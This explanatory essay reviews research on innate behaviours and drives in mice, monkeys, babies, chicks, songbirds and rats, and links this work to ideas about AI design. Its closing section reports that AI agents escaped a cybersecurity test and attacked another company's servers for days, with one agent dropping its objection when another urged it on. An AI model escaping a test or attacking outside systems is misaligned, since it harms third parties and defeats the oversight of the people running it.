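| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Both species freeze at weak threats and run from strong ones, but the open-field mice need about twice the contrast to run. Even with the darkest disc, most of the open-field mice that ran had frozen first. A third species, *P. leucopus*, ran like the prairie mice, which suggests that the common ancestor also did and that the open-field species changed.

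The experimenters then looked for where in the circuit the species differ. An alarming sound produced the same contrast, with 12 of 24 prairie mice running from it but only 1 of 19 open-field mice, so the difference doesn't arise in the eye. Cells in the colliculus also responded similarly to the disc in both species. The difference appeared one step later, in the upper part of the periaqueductal gray. Activity there rose and fell with running speed in the prairie mice but hardly did so in the open-field mice. When Baier and colleagues used light to activate cells in this region, prairie mice tended to speed up and open-field mice to slow down. Silencing the region with a drug made prairie mice run as late as open-field mice normally do.

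Silencing the region did not stop either species from escaping eventually, so other brain pathways must also be able to trigger escape. Baier and colleagues propose that stronger inhibition holds back the escape cells in the open-field species. They suggest that selection might have favoured this change because running to cover is useful in thick vegetation but makes a mouse easy to see in an open field. This is plausible, but they did not measure survival.

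The reaction also depends on the light. In *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, Reinhard, Vastenavondt and colleagues (2025) compared the two deer mice and the laboratory mouse in light like that of a cloudy day and a moonlit night. All three species ran earlier and faster in the dim light. The open-field deer mouse and the laboratory mouse, the two species tested with many repetitions, also got used to the disc less readily in dim light. An inborn reaction can therefore depend partly on circumstances.

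### How mice learn to ignore the disc

A mouse that fled from every passing shadow would find little to eat. Laboratory mice do learn that the disc is harmless, but they learn slowly if they have a shelter. In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025) showed 31 mice the disc four to seven times a day for three days. Over that time the mice froze less and hid for less time, but they still reached the nest about as quickly, possibly because a mouse that has run to shelter doesn't find out what would have happened if it had stayed.

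Mederos and colleagues sped up the learning by blocking the way to the shelter. They showed trapped mice discs of increasing contrast, starting with faint ones, and then removed the barrier. After this training, ordinary mice rarely ran, even from the darkest disc. Mice still ran if the experimenters had switched off the higher visual areas of the cortex during training, but stayed calm if the experimenters switched them off only afterwards. These areas were therefore necessary for learning to suppress the escape, but not for suppressing it once the mice had learned.

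The lasting change is in the vLGN, the structure involved in fear of heights. Most of its cells are inhibitory, and some of them reduce activity in the colliculus. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing these inhibitory cells raised the share of escapes from a faint disc from 37 to 82 percent. Several of Mederos and colleagues' experiments place the memory there:

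- Blocking the fibres from the higher visual areas to the vLGN during training prevented learning, while blocking their fibres to the colliculus did not.
- Silencing the vLGN after training made the mice run again, and they calmed down as soon as the silencing ended.
- Activating the vLGN cells that receive these fibres stopped untrained mice from running.

During training, the disc came to excite these cells more strongly because other cells inhibited them less. The groups were small, mostly six to eleven mice, but the experiments support each other. The result also fits Byrnes's view that experience can slightly change inborn circuits. The cortex learns that the disc is harmless, and the inborn circuit ends up more strongly inhibited.

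With enough repetition, mice lose the reaction even without a barrier. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025) showed mice the disc repeatedly for six days, after which it no longer made them freeze or shelter to any significant degree. Their fear was still weak three weeks later, and also in an unfamiliar arena, whereas learned fears that fade in this way tend to return after a few weeks or in a new place.

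Conway and colleagues then paired the disc with an electric shock to the feet for some of these mice. The next day the disc made them freeze again, but not run for shelter. Shocks without the disc had no such effect. Activity in the colliculus had fallen as the mice got used to the disc, as *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* had suggested it might. When the fear came back, activity did not recover there or in the periaqueductal gray. The restored fear depended instead on cells in the hippocampus, a structure essential for many kinds of memory, and those cells were not necessary for the original reaction. So an observer could not tell from a mouse's freezing under the disc whether its fear was inborn or learned.

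Conway and colleagues also put nine mice through the same course with a disc that darkened without expanding. These mice reared up on their hind legs at first, so they had noticed the disc, but they did not come to fear it, even after the shocks. The expanding disc apparently kept some of its inborn connection to fear even while the mice ignored it.

### Monkeys and snakes

Prepared learning is psychologists' term for an inborn readiness to learn some associations much faster than others. The best-known example comes from a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. The experimenters then made some rats ill and gave others shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour, and the rats that had been shocked avoided the lights and clicks. All the rats had experienced both kinds of signal,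 but they connected illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds.

In 1971 Martin Seligman suggested that human phobias arise in a similar way. People develop phobias of snakes and heights far more often than of cars or electric sockets, even though cars do more harm in modern cities. Perhaps people inherit a readiness to fear what endangered their ancestors, which one bad experience can turn into a phobia. Researchers can't ethically test this by giving children phobias, so the best evidence comes from rhesus monkeys.

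In 1980 Susan Mineka and colleagues compared monkeys born in the wild with monkeys reared in the laboratory. To get food, each monkey had to reach across an open box that held a snake or a harmless object. The wild-born monkeys were clearly afraid of the snakes, even after years in captivity, while the laboratory-reared ones showed only mild reactions. The fear seemed to depend on some experience in the wild.

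Young monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching their parents, as Mineka and colleagues showed in 1984. They are unlikely to learn the fear from snakebites, since few would survive enough of them to learn much. The study used six young monkeys raised in the laboratory with their wild-born parents. The parents feared snakes, but the young monkeys did not, and had never seen their parents meet one. Each young monkey then watched a parent react with fear to real and toy snakes, and calmly to neutral objects. Five of the six quickly developed an intense fear of snakes, which they also showed in a different apparatus and still had three months later.

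In an experiment published in 1989, Michael Cook and Mineka tested whether young monkeys learn to fear anything that frightens their elders. They edited footage of monkeys reacting fearfully to snakes so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting to something else. Laboratory-reared monkeys watched one of four versions over 12 sessions. Those that saw a monkey apparently frightened by toy snakes or a toy crocodile acquired a fear of the object, but those that saw the same reaction apparently caused by flowers or a toy rabbit did not.

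In a 1990 experiment, two groups of monkeys saw how other monkeys reacted to toy snakes and artificial flowers. One group saw fear of the snakes and calm with the flowers, and came to fear snakes but not flowers. The other group saw the reverse and came to fear neither.

When Cook and Mineka used the same video images as signals in a puzzle with food as the reward, monkeys learned about as fast with flowers as with snakes. So the monkeys did not fail to learn a fear of flowers because they found the flowers dull or hard to see on a screen. Monkeys came to fear snakes only when they saw the fright and the snake together. The group that saw fear of flowers saw as much fright and as many snakes as the other group, but did not become afraid of snakes. The whole explanation therefore can't be that watching a frightened monkey makes an observer nervous in general, and that a nervous monkey reacts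 badly to any snake.

The monkeys in these experiments may have started with some fear of snakes. In 2003 Eric Nelson, Steven Shelton and Ned Kalin showed laboratory-born monkeys a snake for the first time. Most became slightly more inhibited, and a few reacted as strongly as wild-born monkeys, though the reaction faded quickly. Some monkeys may therefore inherit a weak wariness of snakes as well as a readiness to learn the fear. The effect of the toy crocodile suggests that whatever they inherit isn't specific to snakes.

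If animals learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, something in their brains must respond differently to snakes before any learning, so even a readiness to learn requires an inborn way to detect snakes. In 2013 Quan Van Le, Lynne Isbell and colleagues reported a possible detector in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from the superior colliculus. They recorded from two macaques that had grown up without meeting snakes. About 40 percent of the visual cells they examined responded more strongly to pictures of snakes than to faces, hands or simple shapes. Two monkeys are a small sample, and nobody has shown that these cells are responsible for the selective learning.

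Watching other monkeys can also prevent the fear. In a 1986 experiment by Mineka and Cook, some laboratory-reared monkeys first watched monkeys that were calm around snakes. Most of them did not become afraid of snakes when they later watched frightened monkeys. Genes make it easy for a monkey to learn to fear snakes, but whether it does depends largely on which monkeys it watches.

### Snakes and people

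In 2009 Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to human babies of nine and ten months, who did not seem afraid of the snakes and reacted to them no differently. The researchers then played a frightened or a happy voice alongside the films to babies between 7 and 18 months old. The babies looked longer at the snakes when the voice was frightened, but the voice made no such difference with other animals. Still photographs did not have this effect, so movement seems to matter.

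LoBue and DeLoache found in 2010 that babies also turn their eyes to a picture of a snake faster than to one of a flower. This could be a sign of fear or only of interest. Cat Thrasher and LoBue (2016) therefore measured the heart rate of babies between six and nine months old and how strongly they startled. Fear makes people startle more strongly. The babies' hearts beat most slowly during the snake films, which usually indicates attention, and they startled less strongly when a frightened voice accompanied those films. However, Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues reported in 2017 that six-month-olds' pupils widened more for snakes than for fish, a sign of arousal. Babies clearly notice snakes and seem ready to connect them with fear in someone's voice, but the evidence that they are afraid of snakes is weak.

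In adults, researchers have mostly tested preparedness by conditioning. From the 1970s, the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of snakes or spiders, or of flowers or mushrooms, and followed some with a mild shock. They measured fear by how much the volunteers sweated. Volunteers seldom learned faster with snakes than with flowers, but in Öhman's experiments the response to snakes lasted longer after the shocks stopped. This slower unlearning became the main human evidence for preparedness.

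Later experiments often failed to find this effect. In a 2018 systematic review, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues collected 32 experiments on pictures of snakes and spiders. In 10 of them, the response to these pictures lasted longer than the response to neutral pictures. Åhs and colleagues concluded that the support for preparedness was weak.

Defenders of the theory can reply that this count is a crude test, because many of the experiments were small and small experiments often miss real effects. If there were no effect, about one or two of the 32 should have found one by chance, but ten did. However, journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which could explain part of the excess. Defenders also argue that a photograph and a mild shock are a poor substitute for meeting a snake, and that sweating measures attention as well as fear. Öhman and Mineka's 2001 case for an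 evolved "fear module" also relied on other evidence, including the monkey experiments and experiments in which people responded to pictures of snakes shown too briefly to recognise.

The positive results may not come from evolution either. In the 1990s Graham Davey showed that people expect a shock after a picture of a snake more than after a picture of something harmless, even before receiving any shocks. A lifetime of stories about snakes could produce that expectation, and the expectation could make the response last longer. Learning may also explain why adults spot snakes quickly. Isabelle Blanchette found in 2006 that adults spot modern dangers such as guns at least as quickly as snakes and spiders, though natural selection cannot have prepared them for guns.

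The adult experiments are therefore weak evidence both for and against an innate readiness to learn to fear snakes, because adult volunteers have had decades of exposure to books, films and other people's reactions. Cook and Mineka could separate readiness from experience because their monkeys had never seen a snake. Even a nine-month-old baby may have seen one in a picture book.

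## Faces and birdsong: how an inborn bias guides learning

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues tested 40 newborns at a median age of nine minutes, when they had seen almost no faces. They moved a head-shaped board in a slow arc in front of each baby and measured how far the baby turned its eyes and head to follow it. The babies followed a board with a face drawn on it further than one with the same features scrambled, and they followed a blank board least.

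A child has to recognise people before it can care about them, so a preference for faces could matter a good deal later. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this preference with two systems, Conspec and Conlern. *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, a review, describes Conspec as a detector beneath the cortex that responds to the arrangement of a face. Conspec turns the newborn towards faces, and Conlern, a system in the cortex, learns to recognise faces from what the baby then sees. Johnson's tracking experiments were one reason for proposing two systems, because the newborn response faded in the second month, while babies later became much better at recognising faces.

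On this theory, the genes avoid the address problem by making the baby look at faces while its cortex is learning. The detector can also be crude, since it only has to distinguish faces from the other things around a cot.

### What newborns prefer

Researchers disagree about whether newborns prefer faces as such. A face is top-heavy because it has two eyes above one mouth. The review *Face Processing in Early Development* describes experiments in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they looked like faces. One suggested reason is that the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. By three months, babies no longer prefer top-heavy patterns in general but still prefer faces, according to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*.

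In *Cortex Is Cortex*, Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade accept that a system beneath the cortex makes newborns look at faces, but they deny that it contains a face template. They point out that the superior colliculus responds more strongly to the upper visual field in general. Newborns also prefer dark eyes on a light background, which could indicate an eye detector, but the contrast between eyes and skin varies among human populations and among primate species. Many of the experiments used moving or flashing pictures, which tend to trigger reflexes.

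There is some evidence for a more specific detector. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, newborns a few hours old follow a face-like pattern better than a top-heavy pattern that doesn't resemble a face. But experience is hard to rule out even at that age, because newborns already prefer their mother's face to a stranger's, which they must have learned. In 2017 Vincent Reid and colleagues tried to rule it out by testing babies before birth. They shone three dots of light through the abdomens of women in late pregnancy and watched the fetuses by ultrasound. The fetuses turned towards the dots more often when two were above one than when the pattern was upside down. Early learning is an unlikely explanation for this, but two dots above one is also a top-heavy pattern, so the result doesn't show that the detector is specific to faces.

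Morton and Johnson's theory could hold even if newborns prefer top-heavy, high-contrast, moving things in general rather than faces specifically. Most such things that come close to a newborn are faces, so the preference would still give the cortex plenty of faces to learn from.

### Chicks and imprinting

Morton and Johnson based their model on chicks. A newly hatched chick follows a conspicuous moving object and soon prefers it to anything else. Biologists call this form of learning imprinting. The object is normally the mother hen, but in a laboratory it can be a red box.

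In the 1980s Johnson and Gabriel Horn hatched chicks in the dark and later let them choose between a stuffed junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, and a version with its parts jumbled. The chicks preferred the intact bird, but not if the jumbled one still had a whole head and neck. They approached a stuffed duck or even a polecat about as readily as the junglefowl. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* likewise describes newborns' preference for faces as not specific to their own species.

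Horn and Brian McCabe found that the inborn preference and the learned one depend on different parts of the brain. They destroyed a small region of the forebrain that chicks need for imprinting. Chicks trained to follow a red box then lost most of their preference for it, while chicks trained to follow a stuffed hen largely kept theirs, presumably because the inborn preference was still working. In a farmyard, the inborn preference would lead the chick to approach a hen, and imprinting would attach it to that particular hen. Besides faces, chicks have inborn preferences for the way animals move, which *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* also treats as guides to later social learning.

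*Origins of Knowledge* reports that researchers have explained the preference for face-like patterns as a way of finding a caregiver. But the review *Face detection mechanisms* reports the same preference in newly hatched tortoises, which have never seen a face and get no parental care. The preference may therefore be older than parental care, or it may have some other use, such as noticing other animals.

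### Monkeys reared without faces

Chicks have an inborn preference for faces before they have ever seen one. Two laboratories reared monkeys with masked carers to find out whether the same is true of primates, and what happens to the cortex when it has no faces to learn from. Their results appear to conflict.

| | Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* | Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* |
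| --- | --- | --- |
| Monkeys reared without faces | 10 Japanese macaques | 3 rhesus macaques |
| Length of deprivation | 6 to 24 months | About a year |
| Main test of looking | Photographs of faces and of objects | 19 photographs containing both faces and hands |
| What the monkeys preferred | Faces | Hands |
| Brain scans | None | No normal face areas |

Sugita also found that the monkeys could tell faces apart before they had met anyone with a visible face. Each monkey then spent a month seeing either only human faces or only monkey faces. After that, they readily told apart faces of the kind they had seen but had marked difficulty with the other kind.

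Arcaro and colleagues scanned their monkeys' brains while the animals looked at pictures. Normally reared monkeys have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. These patches aren't there at birth, but appear over the first five or six months. The three deprived monkeys had no stable face patches, although they had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places. If patches are stable, the pattern of responses should be similar from one scan to the next. Excluding cortex that preferred objects, the correlation between scans for faces was 0.72 in normally reared monkeys and 0.02 in the deprived ones. For hands it was 0.65 in the deprived monkeys, so their cortex could form such patches.

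So far this is what Morton and Johnson's theory predicts, because a cortical system that learns from faces can't develop normally without them. The normally reared monkeys also preferred looking at faces well before their face patches appeared, which fits the idea that looking comes first and trains the cortex.

Researchers disagree about whether monkeys want to look at faces without having learned to. In Arcaro and colleagues' study, all four normally reared monkeys looked more at faces than at hands, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at hands. People had used their hands to feed and play with the deprived monkeys, so Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at whatever has mattered in their lives. They also dispute Sugita's result. By their reading, Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant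 only among the normally reared monkeys.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Sugita's monkeys chose between faces and objects that meant little to them, whereas in the photographs Arcaro and colleagues used, faces competed with the most important things the monkeys knew. A weak inborn pull towards faces could show up in the first test but not the second. The experiments also used different species of monkey. To avoid giving the deprived monkeys early experience of faces, Arcaro and colleagues showed them no pictures of faces until they were 90 days old, and in human babies the newborn response has changed by that age. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on rhesus monkeys only three weeks old and reared without experience of faces as evidence for a coarse inborn representation of faces.

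Arcaro and colleagues answer that a preference that disappears unless the animal sees faces is only weakly innate and hard to distinguish from a learned one. By the definition used here, it would still be innate if it appears before the animal could have learned it. Their experiment could not detect such an early preference, so it is much better evidence about the cortex than about newborns' preferences.

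Sugita's monkeys could have told faces apart with good general eyesight, without any inborn knowledge of faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* describes an artificial network that developed a part specialised for faces although its training pictures contained none. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports a similar result with models of the human face area, and suggests that pictures of other things contain enough face-like shapes, such as circles, to produce it.

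### What late experience can repair

The deprived monkeys have since spent years among animals and people with visible faces. Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, tested three of them two, three and five years after the masks came off. The two with less experience of faces still preferred looking at hands, while the one with five years' experience had lost that preference. In all three, cells in the visual cortex responded to a mixture of faces and hands. The experimenters also showed pictures of 18 monkeys, each with a neutral and a threatening expression. They could tell which individual and which expression a picture showed from the activity of visual cortex cells in normally reared monkeys, but could not reliably tell either from the activity in the deprived monkeys.

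A related paper by Sharma and colleagues emphasizes the recovery more, since the monkeys did eventually become interested in faces and develop cells that respond to them. But in both accounts, the mixture of faces and hands remained. Learning to value faces late is apparently possible, but the cortex then processes them less well.

People born with cataracts provide a human comparison. They see no clear shapes until a surgeon removes the clouded lenses. Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) found that these people's visual cortex was much less selective for faces than normal, but its selectivity for scenes was normal. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a transient neonatal visual deprivation*, studied people who had been blind only briefly after birth. Their early visual areas were impaired, but the later areas still developed the typical organisation into categories. The length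 of the blindness may explain part of the difference between the two results. Mattioni and colleagues also trained an artificial network on pictures that imitated their participants' visual history, and it developed the same pattern, so the recovery need not depend on anything inborn about faces.

The brain's face area may develop even without sight. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* describes brain scans of people blind from birth as they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. The region where sighted people have a face area responded selectively to the faces. Evidently, either touch can supply some of the needed experience, or something other than vision helps determine where the face area forms.

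### Babies in the scanner

*Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) proposes that babies look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people who respond to them, and that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, helps to organise the face areas further back. The inborn element would then be a reward for social contact, perhaps in addition to a face detector. Livingstone and colleagues replied that social experience affects the face areas only indirectly, by teaching babies where to look. They also noted that scans of babies had found no areas that responded more to faces than to objects.

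Newer scans have found such areas. *Origins of face responses in the human cortex* (Saxe and Kosakowski, 2025) reviews a study that obtained usable scans from 65 babies aged two to nine months as they lay awake watching films of faces, hands and feet, toys and landscapes. Three regions responded more to faces than to the rest, even in babies between two and five months old. In adults, one of these regions mainly processes who a person is, another processes changing expressions, and the third, in the medial prefrontal cortex, processes what the person means to the viewer. There was no sign that the third region was the last to start responding to faces, as it should have been if the cortex learned about faces slowly, starting with their shapes.

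This is good evidence against slow development from the back of the brain to the front. It is weaker evidence for anything innate in the cortex, because a two-month-old has already spent many hours looking at faces. Saxe and Kosakowski leave open how much of the early response comes from learning.

### A program that learned to find hands

The deprived monkeys learned about hands because hands did things. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published a computer model that learned about hands similarly. Hands are hard to pick out in a video because they change shape constantly and fill little of the picture. A program that only collects common patterns tends to miss them.

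Ullman and colleagues gave their program one inborn cue, a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image reaches a still patch, which then moves or changes. The moving patch is usually a hand, so the program treated these patches as examples of hands and learned what hands look like. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the rest of the body. Hands it found by appearance then gave it new examples for learning position, and vice versa, without a person labelling any of the video.

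The program next learned to tell where a person was looking from the face alone. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so at each mover event the program recorded the appearance of the face and the direction from the face to the hand, and it learned from these pairs. The program also needed a way to find faces, which Asterisk describes as a second inborn detector. Following someone's gaze helps a child attend to the same things as its carer, and so learn from them.

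The model shows that a simple cue is enough to teach a concept that the cue doesn't contain, but it doesn't show that babies learn this way. Ullman, Dorfman and Harari extended the approach in 2019 to the idea of one thing being inside another. In 2020 Emin Orhan, Vaibhav Gupta and Brenden Lake trained networks on video from cameras worn by three small children, using general learning methods and no built-in detector for movers, and the networks learned many everyday categories. But the children had decided where to point the cameras, so any inborn preferences that guide a child's attention had already shaped the video.

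In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes applies Morton and Johnson's theory to AI. He expects that a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI of general human-level ability that learns much as a brain does, would need some built-in interest in people, language or technology, at least early in training. With curiosity alone, it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The built-in interest would determine what the machine learned about, but it would not make the machine kind, just as an interest in faces does not make a person kind.

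### How a young bird judges its own song

A baby's inborn preference for faces affects what it learns from. Songbirds also inherit a way to judge how well they are learning. A young male zebra finch listens to an adult male, usually his father, and memorises the song. He then practises it thousands of times. His first attempts are babble, but over about two months they become a close copy.

The bird has to hear himself sing to improve. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi deafened young white-crowned sparrows that had heard a tutor but had not yet begun to sing. They never produced the tutor's song, because they could not compare their own notes with their memory of it.

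Dopamine neurons seem to signal the result of this comparison. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in adult zebra finches singing alone. A loudspeaker sometimes distorted one syllable of the song as the bird sang it. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. The birds received no food or other outside reward, so the reward came from the quality of the song itself.

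This signal fits the formula for reward prediction error. Suppose the bird's brain scores each note from 0 to 10 for its likeness to the memorised song. If his recent attempts have averaged 4, a note that scores 6 produces an error of +2. A month later, when he averages 8, a note with the same score produces an error of −2. A fixed standard can therefore keep driving improvement, because the better he sings, the higher a note must score to produce a positive error.

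Jonathan Kasdin, Gadagkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine follows this pattern in young birds as they learn. It rose after notes that were closer than recent attempts to the bird's own eventual adult song, and fell after notes that were further away. The adult song is usually similar to the tutor's but not identical. Dopamine also predicted how the song would later change.

Zebra finches inherit the rule that makes a good copy of a song rewarding, but they learn which song to copy. Those raised by Bengalese finches copy the songs of their foster fathers. In the liking for sugar, by contrast, the genes specify both the reward and the taste that triggers it. *Asterisk* relates song learning to Byrnes's theory by suggesting that the bird's brain first trains something like a Thought Assessor to judge how well a note matches the tutor's song, and then uses that judgement as a reward.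 The recordings are compatible with this account, but they do not show that the brain forms the judgement in that way.

The standard is also partly inborn. A zebra finch that grows up without a tutor sings an abnormal song. In a 2009 study, Olga Fehér and colleagues had young finches learn from these untutored birds, then had each later generation learn from the one before. Each generation altered the song a little, and within three or four generations it resembled the song of wild zebra finches. Young birds will copy a strange song, but they apparently inherit a bias that makes some sounds easier or more attractive to copy than others.

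The same note also has a different effect on the dopamine neurons when a female is present. In 2023 Andrea Roeser, Gadagkar, Goldberg and colleagues found that these neurons responded less to errors in the song while a male was courting, and responded instead to the female's calls when they coincided with his song. A male singing alone is practising, and variation helps him find better notes. In front of a female he has more to gain from performing the best version he already knows, and he can judge whether it is working better from her calls than from his memory of his father's song.

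## Hunger and salt: how a few drives govern a large learner

A mouse that has eaten its fill ignores food but runs to it some hours later, even though it has learned nothing new about the food. Its body has used up energy, a small group of neurons at the base of its brain has become more active, and eating has become more rewarding. Researchers understand the cells behind hunger better than those behind most other drives. Zador, who estimated how much of a brain the genome can specify, now looks to hunger for ideas about how to make AI safer.

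### The neurons behind hunger

AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, are a small group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. They track the body's energy mainly through hormones. Fat cells secrete leptin, which makes the neurons less active (reviewed in *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*). An empty stomach secretes ghrelin, which makes them more active. Their activity therefore rises as an animal goes without food.

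In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson made AgRP neurons in mice sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fibre. Well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Activating about 800 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons was enough, and activating more AgRP neurons made the mice eat more. The light made them eat but not drink, and it worked without training. The link from these neurons to eating therefore looks innate, although the mice had already had a lifetime to learn what their food was.

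Silencing AgRP neurons makes mice stop eating. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, adult mice starve to death beside their food if these neurons are destroyed, but mice that lose them as newborns eat almost normally. Some of the neurons' connections form only about a week after birth, so a newborn's brain can presumably still develop another way to control feeding.

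Hunger also changes how food tastes. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* describes tests in which stimulating AgRP neurons strengthened mice's preference for sweet tastes and made the animals more tolerant of bitter and sour ones. The strength of the inborn liking for sugar therefore varies with hunger.

AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* reports that their activity drops further if the animal is hungrier or the food has more calories. They stay quiet only if signals from the gut then confirm that calories have arrived. The neurons' earlier activity can keep a mouse eating after they fall quiet. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, experimenters stimulated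 the neurons with light before a meal and stopped when the food arrived, and the mice still ate heavily for tens of minutes. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traces this after-effect to neuropeptide Y, a slow-acting chemical that the neurons release.

Researchers disagree about how these neurons motivate an animal. In 2015 Nicholas Betley, Sternson and colleagues found that mice avoid flavours and places they experienced while the neurons were active. This suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that mice learn to do whatever ends it. The experiments that stimulated the neurons before a meal suggest instead that the neurons make food itself more rewarding. Both explanations could be true, and people probably experience hunger in both ways.

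### Rats that had never needed salt

Mice get hungry every day, so they have many chances to learn that food is good when they are hungry. To test whether a drive can change the value of something without such learning, an experimenter needs a drive that the animal has never felt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their feed, so they have never been short of it. Robinson and Berridge (2013) took advantage of this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*.

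Researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When one metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rats then received a squirt of salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by no liquid. The rats did not have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

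One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day they showed the rats the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 percent of them made the facial expressions that go with liking a taste, although they had only ever found this salt disgusting. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable.

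Later that day the squirts resumed. The rats now showed liking for the salt about 40 times as often as before, and disgust less than half as often. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. In a separate test that night, the rats drank 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 normally, which confirmed their appetite for salt.

Five days later, with their salt restored, the rats saw the levers again without squirts. The salt lever lost most of its attraction, even though the rats had liked the strong solution the last time they tasted it.

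The experiment used only twelve rats, but almost all of them changed in the same way. Robinson and Berridge concede that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. Older experiments on actions rather than signals show a more important limit. Rats that have learned an action to obtain salt often do not perform it more when they become salt-deficient until they have tasted salt in that condition. The instant change therefore seems more reliable for signals of salt than for actions that obtain it.

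### Why a stored value is not enough

Suppose a squirt of the strong solution is worth −10 to a rat with enough salt. After 50 pairings, learning from prediction errors would bring the lever's value close to −10. If the brain stored only that number, the value would be the same the next morning, however short of salt the rat had become, and the rat would avoid the lever.

The rat could not learn a positive value during the first test either, because no squirts came. At a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 0 where the rat expected −10 would raise the value to −5, then to −2.5, approaching zero but never becoming positive. Yet the rats treated the lever as attractive from its first appearance.

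Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain keeps a separate learned value for each kind of reward and weights each by current need:

V = m_salt·V_salt + m_sugar·V_sugar + …

In this formula, V_salt is how much salt a signal predicts, and m_salt is how good or bad salt is at the moment. If the salt lever predicts 10 units of salt and m_salt is −1, the lever's value is −10. When the rat becomes deficient in salt and m_salt rises to +1, the value becomes +10 without any new learning, and it returns to −10 when the deficiency ends. The sugar lever keeps its value throughout because it predicts no salt.

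Robinson and Berridge use a different formula, which adds the logarithm of a factor κ (kappa), representing the state of the body, to the old value. They add because multiplying a negative value by a positive factor could never make it positive. When a rat has enough salt, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the old value doesn't change. When the rat is short of salt, κ is much larger, and the sum can become positive.

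Planning is another possible explanation. A rat that sees the lever might imagine the taste of salt and approach because the imagined taste is now appealing. But a planner that relied on remembered rewards would fail too, since every memory of this salt was bad. So some part of the brain has to evaluate the imagined taste according to the body's current needs. Millidge and colleagues also doubt that such elaborate planning is necessary, because fruit flies adjust their choices to their needs without a cortex.

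They tested their own theory on old recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which had learned that some pictures meant juice and others banana. If all the neurons signaled the same overall prediction error, those that responded most to the picture for the largest juice reward should also have responded most to the picture for the largest piece of banana. But the two responses were almost uncorrelated, and in seven neurons the response depended on the kind of reward as well as its value. Data from one monkey are weak evidence, but this result would be surprising if the brain computed only one overall prediction error.

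Byrnes discussed the salt experiment in a 2020 essay, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, because it fits his division of the brain. The Learning Subsystem can learn that a certain lever means a salty taste. The Steering Subsystem receives that prediction, combines it with a measurement of the body's salt and produces a reward. The address problem would arise for a concept such as honesty, but it does not arise here because taste enters the brain by a fixed route.

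### Knowing and caring

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and spent several days attacking another company's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they did it. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Zador draws a lesson for AI design from the incident.

Zador points to evidence that the agents recognised the harm. One wrote that the agents should not damage real infrastructure without permission, but resumed work when another agent urged it on. He concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. To avoid a debate about machine minds, he defines "know" and "care" functionally. A system knows that an act is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes its behaviour.

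By this definition, caring comes in degrees. A few agents left the attack, and the one that objected at least stopped for a while. The definition also doesn't specify the direction of the change, so a program that sought out acts because they were harmful would care about harm too. The salt-deprived rats show how much direction matters. The lever gave them the same information on both days, but it made them back away one day and approach the next.

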